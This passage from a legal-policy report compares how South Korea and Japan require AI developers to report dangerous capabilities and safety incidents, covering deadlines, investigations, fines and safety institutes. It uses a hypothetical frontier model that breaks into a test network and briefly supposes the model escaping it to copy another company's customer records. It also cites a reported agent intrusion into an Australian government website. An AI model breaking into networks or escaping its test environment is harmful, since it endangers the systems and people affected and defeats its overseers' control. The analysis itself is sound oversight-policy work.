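Under that timetable, a developer that confirmed on 1 March that its system was covered would have had to file by 1 June. If it discovered the break-in ability on 10 August, it would have had to update the file by 10 September. Oddly, if it had made that discovery on 2 March, it could apparently have waited almost three months and reported the ability in its first filing.

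The one-month deadline for new risks is the closest any Korean text has come to a deadline for reporting a capability finding, but it is unclear whether the 2026 draft includes it. BSA, an industry body, discusses each incident deadline but does not mention a timetable for the results file. Since BSA objects to a 15-day deadline, it might be expected to object to a one-month deadline too. But it commented selectively, so the omission is weak evidence that the ministry dropped the rule.

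Nothing in these accounts requires a developer to file before release or to wait for the ministry's approval. Under the 2025 timetable, a company could have started selling a model the day after confirming that it was covered and submitted its first filing three months later. For a model still in internal testing, the three months might not have begun, because it is unclear whether the act applies to such a model.

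Late filing also has few immediate consequences, though the duty to file still applies. Shin & Kim note that the ministry can investigate a developer it suspects of not submitting its results, but the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry would still act in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations.

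#### Confidential material

A complete account of the break-in would be useful to a competitor and even more useful to a criminal. Companies that offer high-impact AI must publish the main points of their risk management plans but may leave out trade secrets. Neither Shin & Kim nor Baker Botts describes an equivalent exemption for the Article 32 file, which goes to the ministry, not the public.

South Korea's general freedom of information law lets public bodies withhold business secrets whose release would seriously harm a company, except for information that people need to protect their life or health from the company's activities. But that law deals with requests from the public, and a developer may worry more about theft from the ministry's computers. Without a clear rule on how officials store filings and who may read them, a cautious company has a legitimate reason to keep its account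 short. The ministry could reduce the problem by adding secure handling rules to the notice, or by letting developers show officials the most sensitive test records in person.

### After a safety incident

The second task under Article 32, setting up a system to monitor and respond to incidents, leads to a separate series of reports. The 2026 draft, in BSA's summary of its Article 8, requires the AI business operator concerned to send the ministry:

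- a notice that an incident has occurred, within 24 hours of learning of it;
- a report on the initial measures taken, within 7 days of that notice; and
- a final report on how the company dealt with the incident, within 15 days of the same notice.

If a developer learns of an incident on the morning of 8 March and reports it that day, its report on initial measures is due by 15 March and its final report by 23 March. Both periods run from the first notice, so the two deadlines are only eight days apart. If the developer uses the full 24 hours and reports on the morning of 9 March, the later deadlines move to 16 and 24 March.

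The final report must cover the cause of the incident, the extent of the damage, the follow-up measures (including the removal of any remaining risk), and a plan to prevent a recurrence. BSA lists no required contents for the first notice, so the developer may need to report little more than that an incident has occurred.

A company would need to prepare in advance to meet these deadlines. Judging by Baker Botts' account of the 2025 drafts, officials expect real-time monitoring, set severity levels, a way to stop or roll back a release, and a review after each incident that updates the company's list of risks. The review links the two channels, because the developer should revise the risk assessment in its results file after an incident. The ministry also seems to have become stricter about speed, since the 2025 draft allowed seven days after a serious incident.

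### Is a dangerous ability a risk or an incident?

The network break-in almost certainly counts as a risk and belongs in the results file. The draft defines risk by what could happen, so a risk can exist before anyone has been hurt. The definition also covers the whole lifecycle, which on any ordinary reading includes tests before release. A model that can take over a network could shut down a hospital's systems and endanger patients. Even if an attacker only stole files, the theft would affect privacy and property, which are both basic rights.

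The finding belongs in the file even if the developer argues that an ability is not yet a risk because harm also requires an attacker with access to the model and a network with weak defences. Those factors affect the size of the risk, and the purpose of the assessment that Article 32 requires is to weigh them. This conclusion depends little on the draft, because the act already requires developers to identify risks throughout the lifecycle, and the ordinary meaning of "risk" includes harm that has not happened.

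Bae, Kim & Lee report that the 2025 draft limited its definition of risk to technically foreseeable cases. The 2026 wording, as BSA quotes it, has no such limit. The limit would have been more useful to a developer that never tested its model for network break-ins than to one that had seen its model break into a network, because the second developer could hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

The same break-in is very unlikely to count as a safety incident. A safety incident requires a malfunction or similar cause that made a risk materialise or seriously harmed public safety. The test harmed nobody, and the model did what its testers asked, which is not obviously a malfunction.

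The ministry cannot have intended every risk that a developer identifies to count as an incident, because a company would then have to send three reports for each line of its risk assessment. But the draft can be read literally that way. It builds its definition of an incident on the word "risk", which it defines as a possibility of harm, so one could say that the possibility became real on the day the model proved able to break in. The ministry could remove the ambiguity by defining an incident in terms of harm that has occurred.

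The answer changes if the model escapes the closed test network. If, for example, it copies customer records from another company's server, it has actually harmed privacy, and the 24 hours would probably start when the developer found out. A criminal's use of the released model is a harder case, because the model may have worked as designed. Whether that is an incident depends on how broadly "similar cause" is read. BSA seems to assume that misuse can count, as it includes malicious misuse among the AI safety incidents that companies' cybersecurity teams already handle.

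A developer should report the successful test in its results file, but probably has no duty to report it within 24 hours. If the ministry has dropped the 2025 deadline for new risks, the developer could wait until the whole file is due. By then the model might have been on sale for months, and the hospitals and power companies that officials could have warned would have had no chance to prepare.

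### Industry's objections

BSA agrees that only severe incidents should trigger a report, but argues that the draft's definitions do not achieve this. It asks whether harm to a person's body must be physical, and how serious it must be. It also objects that the constitution's long list of basic rights makes the definition very broad. A company could therefore struggle to tell a reportable incident from an ordinary error such as an inaccurate answer.

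BSA is right about the wording. The draft lists two alternative kinds of incident, and only the second, harm to public safety, has to be serious. Suppose a covered chatbot has one million daily users in Korea and gives each of them five answers a day. If one answer in 100,000 makes a false and damaging statement about a real person, that is 50 such answers a day. If each counted as a realised risk to someone's rights, the company would have to file 150 reports a day with the ministry, three for each answer. Officials would struggle to find the dangerous cases among them.

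BSA wants the ministry to define both "risk" and "AI safety incident" by concrete harm above a high threshold, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. This is sensible for incidents, but applying it to risks could seriously weaken reporting, because the definition of "risk" determines what developers have to identify and report in the results file. If "risk" came to mean harm that had occurred, the break-in test would also disappear from the file. A definition based on the possibility of severe harm would keep the test in. The safest course would be to narrow the definition of an incident and leave the definition of risk as it is.

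BSA also complains that it is unclear when the 24 hours start. A company might first suspect an incident, then have good reason to believe it happened, and finally confirm it, and the draft does not specify which of these counts as learning of it. If a developer suspects an incident on 8 March and confirms it on 22 March, counting from suspicion makes the first notice due on 9 March and the final report due by 24 March. Counting from confirmation moves these deadlines to 23 March and 7 April.

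BSA asks the ministry to start the reporting period only when a company confirms an incident. That would spare companies from reporting false alarms, but it would also let a company postpone its report by investigating slowly. It would be better to start the period when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Engineers would still have time to rule out an obvious mistake, and an official could later check the company's internal messages to see when it had grounds for that belief. A company that later found it had been wrong could withdraw the notice.

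The draft also leaves open which company has to report when several are involved. A developer may not hear about an incident at a business that uses its model, and BSA does not want anyone penalised for failing to report what it could not reasonably have known. This danger seems limited, since the 24 hours begin when a company learns of the incident. A more likely problem is that nobody reports. If a covered model fails at a hospital that merely uses it, the hospital may have no duty to report under Article 32, while the developer, which does have that duty, is unaware of the failure. The ministry could require business customers to inform the developer, which would help more than an exemption.

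BSA's objection to the length of the deadlines is stronger for the final report than for the first notice. It may be impossible to establish a cause, measure the damage and remove the remaining risk in 15 days, and the engineers who write the report are often the ones who should be repairing the system. BSA proposes that companies submit the final report as soon as practicable, but this would be hard to enforce without a fixed date. The ministry could keep the 15-day deadline, accept an incomplete report then, and set a later date for the rest. BSA also asks that companies be allowed to use their existing procedures, such as those based on ISO/IEC 27035, an international standard for security incidents. This seems harmless as long as the ministry still receives the reports.

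BSA has warned that companies might assess fewer risks. If harm occurred, a company that had never listed the risk could more easily argue that no "risk" as the draft defines it had materialised, though this would be a weak defence because the definition does not depend on what the company listed. Still, a company's lawyers might prefer a short list, and running fewer tests is an easy way to keep it short. The ministry could counter this by requiring every covered developer to run a minimum set of tests, including one for cyber abilities, and report the results whatever the outcome.

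### Deadlines elsewhere

BSA also argues that 24 hours is out of line with the EU and California. The EU figures it cites come from Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, a category closer to Korea's high-impact AI than to its high-performance AI. The act separately requires reports "without undue delay" for the most powerful general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in early 2027, will require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, according to 김 (2026), *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화*.

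| Jurisdiction | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| South Korea (2026 draft) | 24 hours after learning of it; two more reports within 7 and 15 days of the first |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days if it may have caused a death; 2 days for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
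| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York (from early 2027) | 72 hours |

The Korean draft has the strictest deadlines of these for most incidents, but the gap is smaller for the gravest, where California also allows 24 hours and the EU two days. Unlike California's law and the EU's rule for high-risk systems, the draft sets the same deadlines for every incident, regardless of severity. Requiring reports within a day for the most dangerous incidents and within three or more days for the rest would answer much of BSA's criticism and give officials fewer trivial notices to read.

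None of these deadlines would apply to the break-in on the test network. The EU's definition of a serious incident, as BSA quotes it, covers only incidents that involve death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. California's definition, described earlier, would not cover the break-in either.

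There is still a good case for an early first notice. Companies build one general-purpose model into many services, so a fault in the model can spread to all of them. 김 gives this as the EU's reason for managing risks from the development stage. If an agent breaks into one customer's network, other customers running the same agent may be exposed the next day. Officials who hear of it within a day can warn them before anyone has worked out the cause. The main burden on the company is writing a short message, provided that the ministry accepts a first notice with many blanks.

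A recent case in Australia suggests that speed is only part of the problem with incident reporting. The Australian government has said that OpenAI notified it in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government judged the information it received then to be insufficient, according to 김, and in November it announced plans for a law with mandatory incident reports, independent evaluations and a new regulator. A government can receive a notice and still lack the details it needs to respond, which is a reason to keep the Korean draft's second and third reports even if the ministry relaxes their deadlines.

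### Changes under discussion

The act itself may change before the ministry completes the notice. BSA wanted the ministry to wait for the group on improving the act, and that group moved on to drafting amendments in September (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). A linked working party is preparing the text and is also considering AI agents and robots.

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues, would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. This might prevent some incidents, but 안 does not mention any new duty to report.

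A bill from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues comes closer to addressing the problem of capability findings. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models, which somewhat understates Article 32. If the final text sets no compute threshold, the state could designate models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a clear improvement on the present rule. But officials would need to know what a model can do before designating it, and Article 32 would still not require developers to tell them about models below 10^26 operations.

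## South Korea: high-impact AI records and the ministry's power to demand them

Much of the AI that affects people's lives in South Korea takes only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train. The act regulates this AI as "high-impact AI", based on how companies use it, and leaves nearly all the resulting records with the companies. Officials must use the investigation power in Article 40 to see those records or any details missing from an Article 32 file.

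### Deciding whether a system is high-impact

A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and a company uses it in one of the fields listed in Article 2. CSET's translation lists ten: energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis for criminal investigations, transport, public-sector decisions about citizens, student assessment, and judgments that significantly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions. The government can add more fields by presidential decree. An IAPP opinion article criticised the ministry for adding none in its September 2025 draft.

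Each company decides whether its own system is high-impact. Article 33 requires it to review this "in advance", which Future of Privacy Forum takes to mean before launch. Asia Business Daily reported that, under the draft decree of November 2025, officials were to weigh the field of use, the severity of the risk and the possible harm to fundamental rights. The ministry's guideline adds criteria and examples for each field, according to Baker Botts.

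A company that is unsure whether its AI is high-impact can ask the ministry to confirm, supporting its request with documents such as an overview of the service. The ministry can consult an expert committee, and the draft decree gave it 30 days to reply.

The ministry is unlikely to learn much about dangerous abilities from these requests, because they are voluntary and concern what a system is for. An electricity company that uses a general-purpose model to help run the grid has to review the model under Article 33, but it may know nothing about the developer's break-in test.

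Companies also find the category hard to apply. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reported several examples that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. The act mentions loan assessments but not insurance pricing or automated investment, and hiring but not other personnel decisions. Even if an employee makes the final decision, the company still has to work out how much the AI's score influenced the result. If loan officers overrule the score in only three cases out of a thousand, the system is in practice making the decisions.

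Kang said that some companies were considering a separate "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers without qualifying as high-impact. Choi, the law professor, has complained that "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation". His main example, in Financial News (2026), was the definition of high-impact AI. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) had raised similar concerns, objecting to the draft decree's process for deciding which systems count as high-impact.

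### What the company has to do, and who sees the records

Once a system counts as high-impact, the company has five continuing duties under Article 34 and should try to carry out an impact assessment under Article 35. Shin & Kim and the Future of Privacy Forum describe these provisions as follows.

| Duty | What the company does | What it must post publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Sets up and operates a plan | Main points of the plan |
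| Explanation | Plans how to explain results, including the main criteria and an overview of the training data, within technical limits | Main points of the plan |
| User protection | Sets up and operates protective measures | The measures |
| Human oversight | Has people manage and supervise the system | Their names and contact details |
| Record-keeping | Keeps documents showing these measures for five years | Nothing |
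| Impact assessment | Makes an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights | Nothing |

The company posts the public items on its website or at its premises and may leave out trade secrets. It does not have to send any of the material to the ministry.

If a bank's tests show that its loan model rejects applicants from one district twice as often as applicants elsewhere with the same income and debts, the bank should address the problem in its risk management and keep the documents. Its website might tell customers only that it checks for unfair outcomes, and a ministry official reading the site would learn no more than they do.

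Companies are more likely to share their impact assessments, though not necessarily with the ministry. Article 35 says that operators "shall endeavor" to carry one out, which Future of Privacy Forum reads as optional. Operators have an incentive to do so because government agencies must give priority to assessed products when they buy high-impact AI. A city choosing software to screen benefit claims might therefore see an assessment that the ministry does not. On 22 January 2026, the ministry published guidance on how to carry out the assessments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released guidelines on AI impact assessment* (2026).

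The draft decree also treated companies that complied with certain other laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, as having met the corresponding duties under the AI Basic Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork for makers of medical software, but as a result another authority may know more about a high-impact system than the ministry responsible for AI.

### A bank that provides loans, not AI

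Kang used loan screening to show how a bank might argue that the act doesn't apply to it, even though Article 2 names loan screening.

Suppose the bank builds its own model and its staff use it to score applications. The duties fall on two kinds of AI business operator, developers and deployers. In its newsletter on the content industry, Shin & Kim describes a developer as a company that develops AI and provides it, such as Naver or OpenAI. A deployer provides AI products or services using AI that a developer has provided. The bank provides loans and has not provided its model to anybody, so it is arguably not a developer. It is arguably not a deployer either, because no developer provided the model to it.

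On this reading, the bank would not have to keep the records, publish anything or tell applicants that AI assessed them. The ministry could not use Article 40 to demand the records, because the bank would have no duty that officials could suspect it of breaching.

Kang did not claim that in-house systems are exempt, but any lawyer advising a bank could foresee that argument, and the proposal at the seminar was to clarify the definitions before companies relied on it. Shin & Kim appears to take the broader view that the act covers these systems. Its February 2026 guide says that a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening services is a developer, a deployer and a provider of high-impact AI. The broader view seems better, because banks commonly screen loans for their own use and the Assembly would have achieved little by listing loan assessments if the act did not cover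 those systems. But the statute uses the word "provide", which a guideline cannot change.

Even a bank that accepts that the act applies could avoid telling applicants that it uses AI. According to Shin & Kim, companies need not give advance notice of AI that they use solely for internal business purposes. A bank could say that scoring is internal, even though it affects the applicant. Kang worries that people who do not know AI was involved cannot challenge the result or seek a remedy.

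A related problem, according to the law professor Park, is that the ministry's rules moved the act away from protecting "affected persons" and towards protecting "users", including companies that deploy AI. If the bank buys its model from a software company, the bank may be the user whom the software company has to protect, while the applicant who is refused a loan has weaker protection.

If the bank's argument succeeded, a frontier laboratory could use it too, for a model that it keeps for its own research.

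### Opening an investigation under Article 40

The ministry can investigate a company that it suspects of breaching the rules on labelling AI output, the Article 32 safety duty or the duties for high-impact AI. In Future of Privacy Forum's account, the procedure has three stages:

1. Officials demand relevant data from the company.
2. If necessary, they visit its premises and examine business records, operational documents and other important material.
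3. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop it and put it right.

South Korea's general law on administrative investigations also applies. It normally requires officials to give seven days' written notice, unless a warning would let the company destroy evidence.

Outside reports can prompt an investigation, which worried small companies before the act took effect. At a meeting with the ministry in April 2025, a start-up representative said that one malicious complaint could force a company without a legal team to divert its staff long enough to ruin it. The ministry offered to put exceptions in the Enforcement Decree. Others at the meeting replied that exceptions without clear criteria would only give officials more discretion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

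Article 40 could be effective when officials already know roughly what to look for. Suppose a former employee tells the ministry that a covered model broke into its developer's test network and that the developer never filed the result. Officials could demand the test logs, see that the model succeeded once in fifty attempts, and order the developer to submit a proper assessment.

The ministry's case is much weaker if the developer mentioned the cyber ability in its file but left out the details. An official may want the success rate, but that is different from suspecting a breach. Until the ministry adopts the safety notice, the developer can argue that no binding rule required it to include the rate. An informal question would probably be the sensible first step, though the developer could decline to answer.

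It is also unclear whether officials could demand a new test. Future of Privacy Forum describes powers over data, records and documents, terms that fit existing evidence. If the developer has never tested the model on a network, it may have nothing to hand over. The ministry might fill the gap by ordering the developer to carry out the risk assessment that Article 32 requires, but only after establishing that the developer had failed to carry one out.

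### When a company can be fined

Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won, about US$20,000. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine: ignoring a corrective order, failing to tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a required domestic representative. Its list does not include failing to submit safety results under Article 32.

| Breach | Can the ministry fine the company at once? |
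|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a service uses high-impact or generative AI | Yes |
| Not appointing a required domestic representative | Yes |
| Not labelling AI output | No, only after the company ignores an order |
| Not meeting the high-impact duties | No, only after the company ignores an order |
| Not filing safety results under Article 32 | No, only after the company ignores an order |

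The ministry can therefore fine a developer that withholds the break-in result only after it has suspected a breach, investigated, confirmed the breach and issued an order. If the developer files by the order's deadline, it pays no fine for the months of delay. The ministry doesn't need to issue an order before fining a chatbot company that forgets to tell its users they are dealing with AI.

The three grounds also leave out refusing to hand over documents. This could cause trouble when a developer disputes that it is covered. To order the developer to file, the ministry has to show that the developer's system meets the compute condition, and the best evidence is in the developer's training logs. A developer near the threshold might prefer to withhold them. Officials could try to inspect the records in person, but that is of little use if the company keeps them in California.

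The fine is tiny for anyone covered by Article 32. The training run estimated earlier at roughly $140 million would cost about 7,000 times the maximum fine. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

An order may still have more effect than the fine alone would. Large companies usually obey formal orders from governments in whose markets they sell, and a dispute with the ministry could put off public-sector customers. Shin & Kim also notes that a foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it is fined for disobeying a corrective order, even if it is below all the size thresholds. These consequences do little to deter a developer that expects the ministry never to find out about a violation.

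### The grace period

The ministry has largely suspended these powers during a grace period that began when the act took effect on 22 January 2026 and will last until at least 22 January 2027.

The planned grace period became broader as the act's start date approached. The September 2025 plan postponed fines, and IAPP's contributor quotes ministry documents that describe an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". On 29 October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a National Assembly committee that he was considering pausing investigations too, to relieve start-ups. Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon* reports that Hwang Jeong-a, a member of the committee, asked for three years for start-ups and venture companies. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December the ministry rejected calls to suspend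 the duties themselves.

The final arrangement covers investigations, corrective orders and fines, and Shin & Kim describes it as applying to businesses generally. The minister had justified the concession by the needs of start-ups, so it also benefits the world's richest AI developers, who don't share those needs. Companies can take questions to a help desk. They must still comply, but those that don't will normally receive guidance.

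The exceptions to the pause, for cases such as loss of life or human rights violations, would usually apply only after somebody has been harmed. A model's success on a closed test network has harmed nobody, so a developer suspected of omitting that success from a filing would probably not face an investigation before 2027. The exceptions fit the loan model better because unfair rejections could violate applicants' rights, though the ministry might not consider one bank's error serious enough.

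ZDNet Korea's November 2026 coverage of the act mentions no Article 40 investigation. This is only weak evidence that there has been none, since the ministry might not announce one, but no investigations would be expected during the grace period.

### What the AI safety institute can test

The government could also discover dangerous abilities by testing models itself. The Korean AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Seongnam, south of Seoul, and Article 12 of the act now provides its legal basis. The OECD describes it as a specialised body that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks.

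Staff at South Korea's AI Safety Institute test recent Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action by agents, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in a 19 November 2026 interview with ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작"* (2026), that the institute had evaluated models from the national foundation model project, helped Kakao and the National Assembly assess AI before they used it, and studied the safety of agents with a research body in Singapore. Its testing in Korean is useful because a model can respond safely to a request in English and less safely to the same request in Korean.

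Kim wants cyber tests to have evaluators watch a model find a weakness, enter a system and reach its goal, as the model in the network break-in did, and not only solve separate security puzzles. Such tests take longer, and evaluators have to repeat them, so they need more computing power and money. For example, if a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, an evaluator needs 149 runs to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%. The institute has asked the government for an isolated facility where companies could share equipment and run dangerous tests without endangering other systems.

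The larger obstacle is getting access to the models. Kim said that the institute has not yet solved the problem of getting access before release, and that companies do not let it in just because it wants to run an evaluation. He hopes to secure access through diplomacy and new rules, which implies that the institute cannot compel it now. Without the developer's help, it can presumably test a foreign model only once the public can use it. The state-funded Korean models are easier to access, though Solar Open, the one measured earlier, used only about a seventieth of the compute threshold in Article 32.

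Kim also stressed that the institute supplies evidence but does not approve or stop releases. Companies and the government decide whether to launch a product or restrict a function. If the institute's staff reproduced the network break-in a week before launch, they could warn the ministry but could not delay the launch.

Several of its newer projects concern harm after release. It plans to open a portal, possibly in early 2027, where people can report dangerous cases and get help or a referral to the right authority. On 12 November 2026, the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and risks. The institute checks these reports and shares them with the companies concerned. Kim proposed a procedure for obtaining information about accidents abroad that hurt Korean users, including logs of the AI's inputs and actions. These are useful sources of incident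 reports, but members of the public cannot see what happened on a developer's closed test network.

### Is the law toothless?

Critics had called the regime too weak before it began. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, wrote for IAPP that the act was largely an empty shell. He pointed to the postponed fines, their low maximum and the small number of companies covered. He also objected that the draft decree would exempt a company using another developer's AI from taking separate measures if that developer had met its obligations. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, summed up the two sides of the wider dispute over the decree as "Effectively unregulated" and "Detrimental to competitiveness".

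Min expected real oversight to come from privacy law, which has an experienced regulator. Later events give this some support. In February 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible privacy breaches, which is far more disruptive than a 30-million-won fine. Privacy law could also help the loan applicant, since the bank's model processes personal data. But it would help little with the network break-in, because the passwords and files on the test network may all be invented and so not be personal data.

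The government argues that South Korea needs only the minimum necessary regulation while its industry grows, with guidance before fines. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* describes this as the principle behind the September 2025 draft. A new law full of undefined terms is a poor basis for punishing people, and small companies could spend a lot on lawyers just to learn whether it applies to them. A five-person start-up that has to assign two people to an investigation for a month loses 40% of its working time in that period.

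This is a good argument for enforcing the high-impact rules leniently at first, but a much weaker one for leniency under Article 32. The few companies that can train models with 10^26 operations have plenty of lawyers. The ministry could keep the grace period for small companies and end it for high-performance AI without harming start-ups. It could do this by changing its own enforcement policy, whereas raising the fines would require the Assembly to amend the act.

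ITIF would reduce the paperwork instead, replacing the duties in Articles 33 to 35 and relying more on tests of deployed systems. This could work well for the loan model, since an evaluator can submit thousands of invented applications and compare the results. But abolishing the records would also remove evidence that investigators might need later and that tests can't provide, such as whether the bank knew about the unfair rejections. Keeping records for five years is also not obviously a heavy burden for a bank.

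### Guidelines and amendments in late 2026

The ministry has mainly tried to address the confusion through guidelines. It revised the guideline on identifying high-impact AI on 29 January 2026, a week after publishing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026) reported that the ministry began another revision in September to make the criteria more concrete and clarify companies' duties on risk management and user protection. Bae said then that the country needed responsible development more than a slower pace. Kang's questions two months later suggest that the new guidance had not resolved the confusion.

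Amendments to the act could go further, and Park notes that the presidential AI council had already called for them in its national action plan, to correct flaws in how the regime divides responsibility. According to ZDNet Korea headlines, the council decided at its third full meeting, on 6 November 2026, that new AI legislation should start with amendments to existing laws, and the government said on 16 November that it would improve the AI Basic Act to support business innovation. Given that emphasis on business, stronger penalties seem unlikely soon.

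At the seminar on 16 November, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, called for a clearer division of responsibility between developers and the companies that run their AI. He wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and victims to have a route to compensation. He also urged lawmakers to assess the economic and social effects of any new rule before adopting it. A direct fine for failing to file under Article 32 should do fairly well in such an assessment, because it would add no paperwork to the existing duty and would give developers a reason to report before the ministry asked.

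## Japan: what the government may ask for and what companies must answer

Japanese officials who want to know whether a company's model can break into a network have to ask the company. The AI Promotion Act does not let them compel an answer, but they can cite some of its provisions in a letter requesting one.

The letter would probably come from the Cabinet Office, which does the administrative work of the AI Strategic Headquarters. In the translation by Japanese Law Translation, these are the provisions that could support it:

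| Provision | Who acts | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Companies that develop, provide or use AI | Must cooperate with government measures |
| Article 13 | National government | Establishes guidelines in line with international norms |
| Article 16 | National government | Collects information on trends, analyses cases of infringed rights, gives guidance and advice |
| Article 25(1) | AI Strategic Headquarters | May request materials from public bodies |
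| Article 25(2) | AI Strategic Headquarters | May ask anyone else for "necessary cooperation" when "particularly necessary" |

Article 3 also calls for transparency in the process of developing AI. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office explained the draft bill article by article to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. Its note, *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), gives as examples watermarks on AI output, controls on personal data, and telling those concerned how a developer collects its data, but does not mention sending test results to officials.

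None of the articles creates a filing duty, a reporting threshold or a penalty. The only time limits apply to the government, which must, for example, publish its AI plan "without delay" once the cabinet approves it.

The government could not add a filing duty by cabinet order either. Japan's Cabinet Act allows such an order to impose duties only where a statute delegates that power, and Article 28 of the AI Promotion Act delegates only matters concerning the headquarters. Unlike a change to the Korean thresholds, a filing duty in Japan would need a new law from the Diet, the national parliament.

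### What "must cooperate" means

The act's strongest wording on companies is in Article 7, under which utilization business operators "must cooperate" with government measures. Under Articles 6 and 8, research institutes and citizens need only "endeavor to cooperate". Japanese Law Translation's bilingual text shows the same contrast in the Japanese. The Cabinet Office's note gives companies' importance in bringing research into everyday use as the reason for the firmer wording.

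The definition covers anyone who "intends to develop or provide" AI products or services, including a developer that has not released anything. A company still testing its model therefore can't argue, as it could in South Korea, that it has not yet provided AI to anybody. A laboratory that only does research might still claim that only the softer duty in Article 6 applies to it.

The company's obligation is much less clear. Article 7 requires cooperation with "measures", and no article mentions test results. A company that received the official's letter could fairly ask which measure it must cooperate with. Fukuoka (2025), in *AI新法を読み解く*, a law firm newsletter on the bill, regards the duty as one of principle because it only calls for cooperation and has no penalty. He mistakenly says that the article on citizens has the same strong wording. His reading of the duty still carries some weight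 because he was a member of the government's study group on AI law, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024).

Other law firms go a little further. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor I Japan* (2025) calls the responsibilities non-binding, "meaning that there are no penalties for non-compliance", and Oh-Ebashi (2025) calls the whole act a "non-binding framework law". These descriptions are right in practice but slightly imprecise, since a duty can exist without a penalty. An official can quote "must cooperate" in a letter, and a company's board may find the words awkward to ignore, but the act does not oblige the company to hand over any particular document.

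### Public bodies and everyone else

Article 25 gives the AI Strategic Headquarters its own power to ask for information. The headquarters may request materials, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments, incorporated administrative agencies and other public corporations whenever it finds this necessary for its work. It may ask anyone else, including companies, only for "necessary cooperation", and only when it finds this "particularly necessary". The Japanese text uses *motomeru* (to request or call for) for public bodies and the more deferential *irai suru* (to ask) for everyone else.

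The Cabinet Office's note describes the clause on outsiders as a fallback for when help from public bodies is not enough, and gives hearings with outside experts as the expected use. It cites matching clauses in older laws on intellectual property and ocean policy. The government's one-page summary of the enacted law mentions only requests to administrative bodies and the like. The Cabinet Office therefore does not seem to have written the clause with test logs in mind. Still, the wording plainly includes companies, and the note refers to information that outsiders hold. A letter asking for the break-in result would fit the text, although it would be an unusual use of the clause.

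The power over public bodies could matter more, because Japan's AI safety institute is part of one. The government established the institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to Morrison Foerster. IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, and the Cabinet Office's note lists it among the bodies that the headquarters might approach. If the institute had tested the model and seen it take over a network, or if the developer had sent the institute its own results, the headquarters could request the report from the head of IPA without contacting the developer.

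The act has no penalty for a public body that declines, but an agency that depends on a ministry for its budget is unlikely to refuse a body chaired by the Prime Minister. A confidentiality agreement between the institute and the developer would be a bigger obstacle, since Article 25 does not expressly override one. The institute can also hand over only what it has, so the request will produce nothing if the developer never gave it access to the model or the results.

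The act also does not oblige the institute to volunteer a finding, so somebody at the headquarters has to know enough to ask for it. This is less of a problem than with a private company, because news of a serious result would probably reach the headquarters through other parts of government. All ministers belong to it, and White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* describes a promotion council under it with around forty officials from across government.

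A company that expected only the institute's technical staff to read its results may send less once its lawyers point out that ministers can request the file. Its results are better protected from the public, because Japan's freedom of information laws generally exempt business information that a company supplied voluntarily on a reasonable condition of secrecy, unless disclosure is necessary to protect people's lives, health, livelihoods or property.

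### Can officials ask before anyone is hurt?

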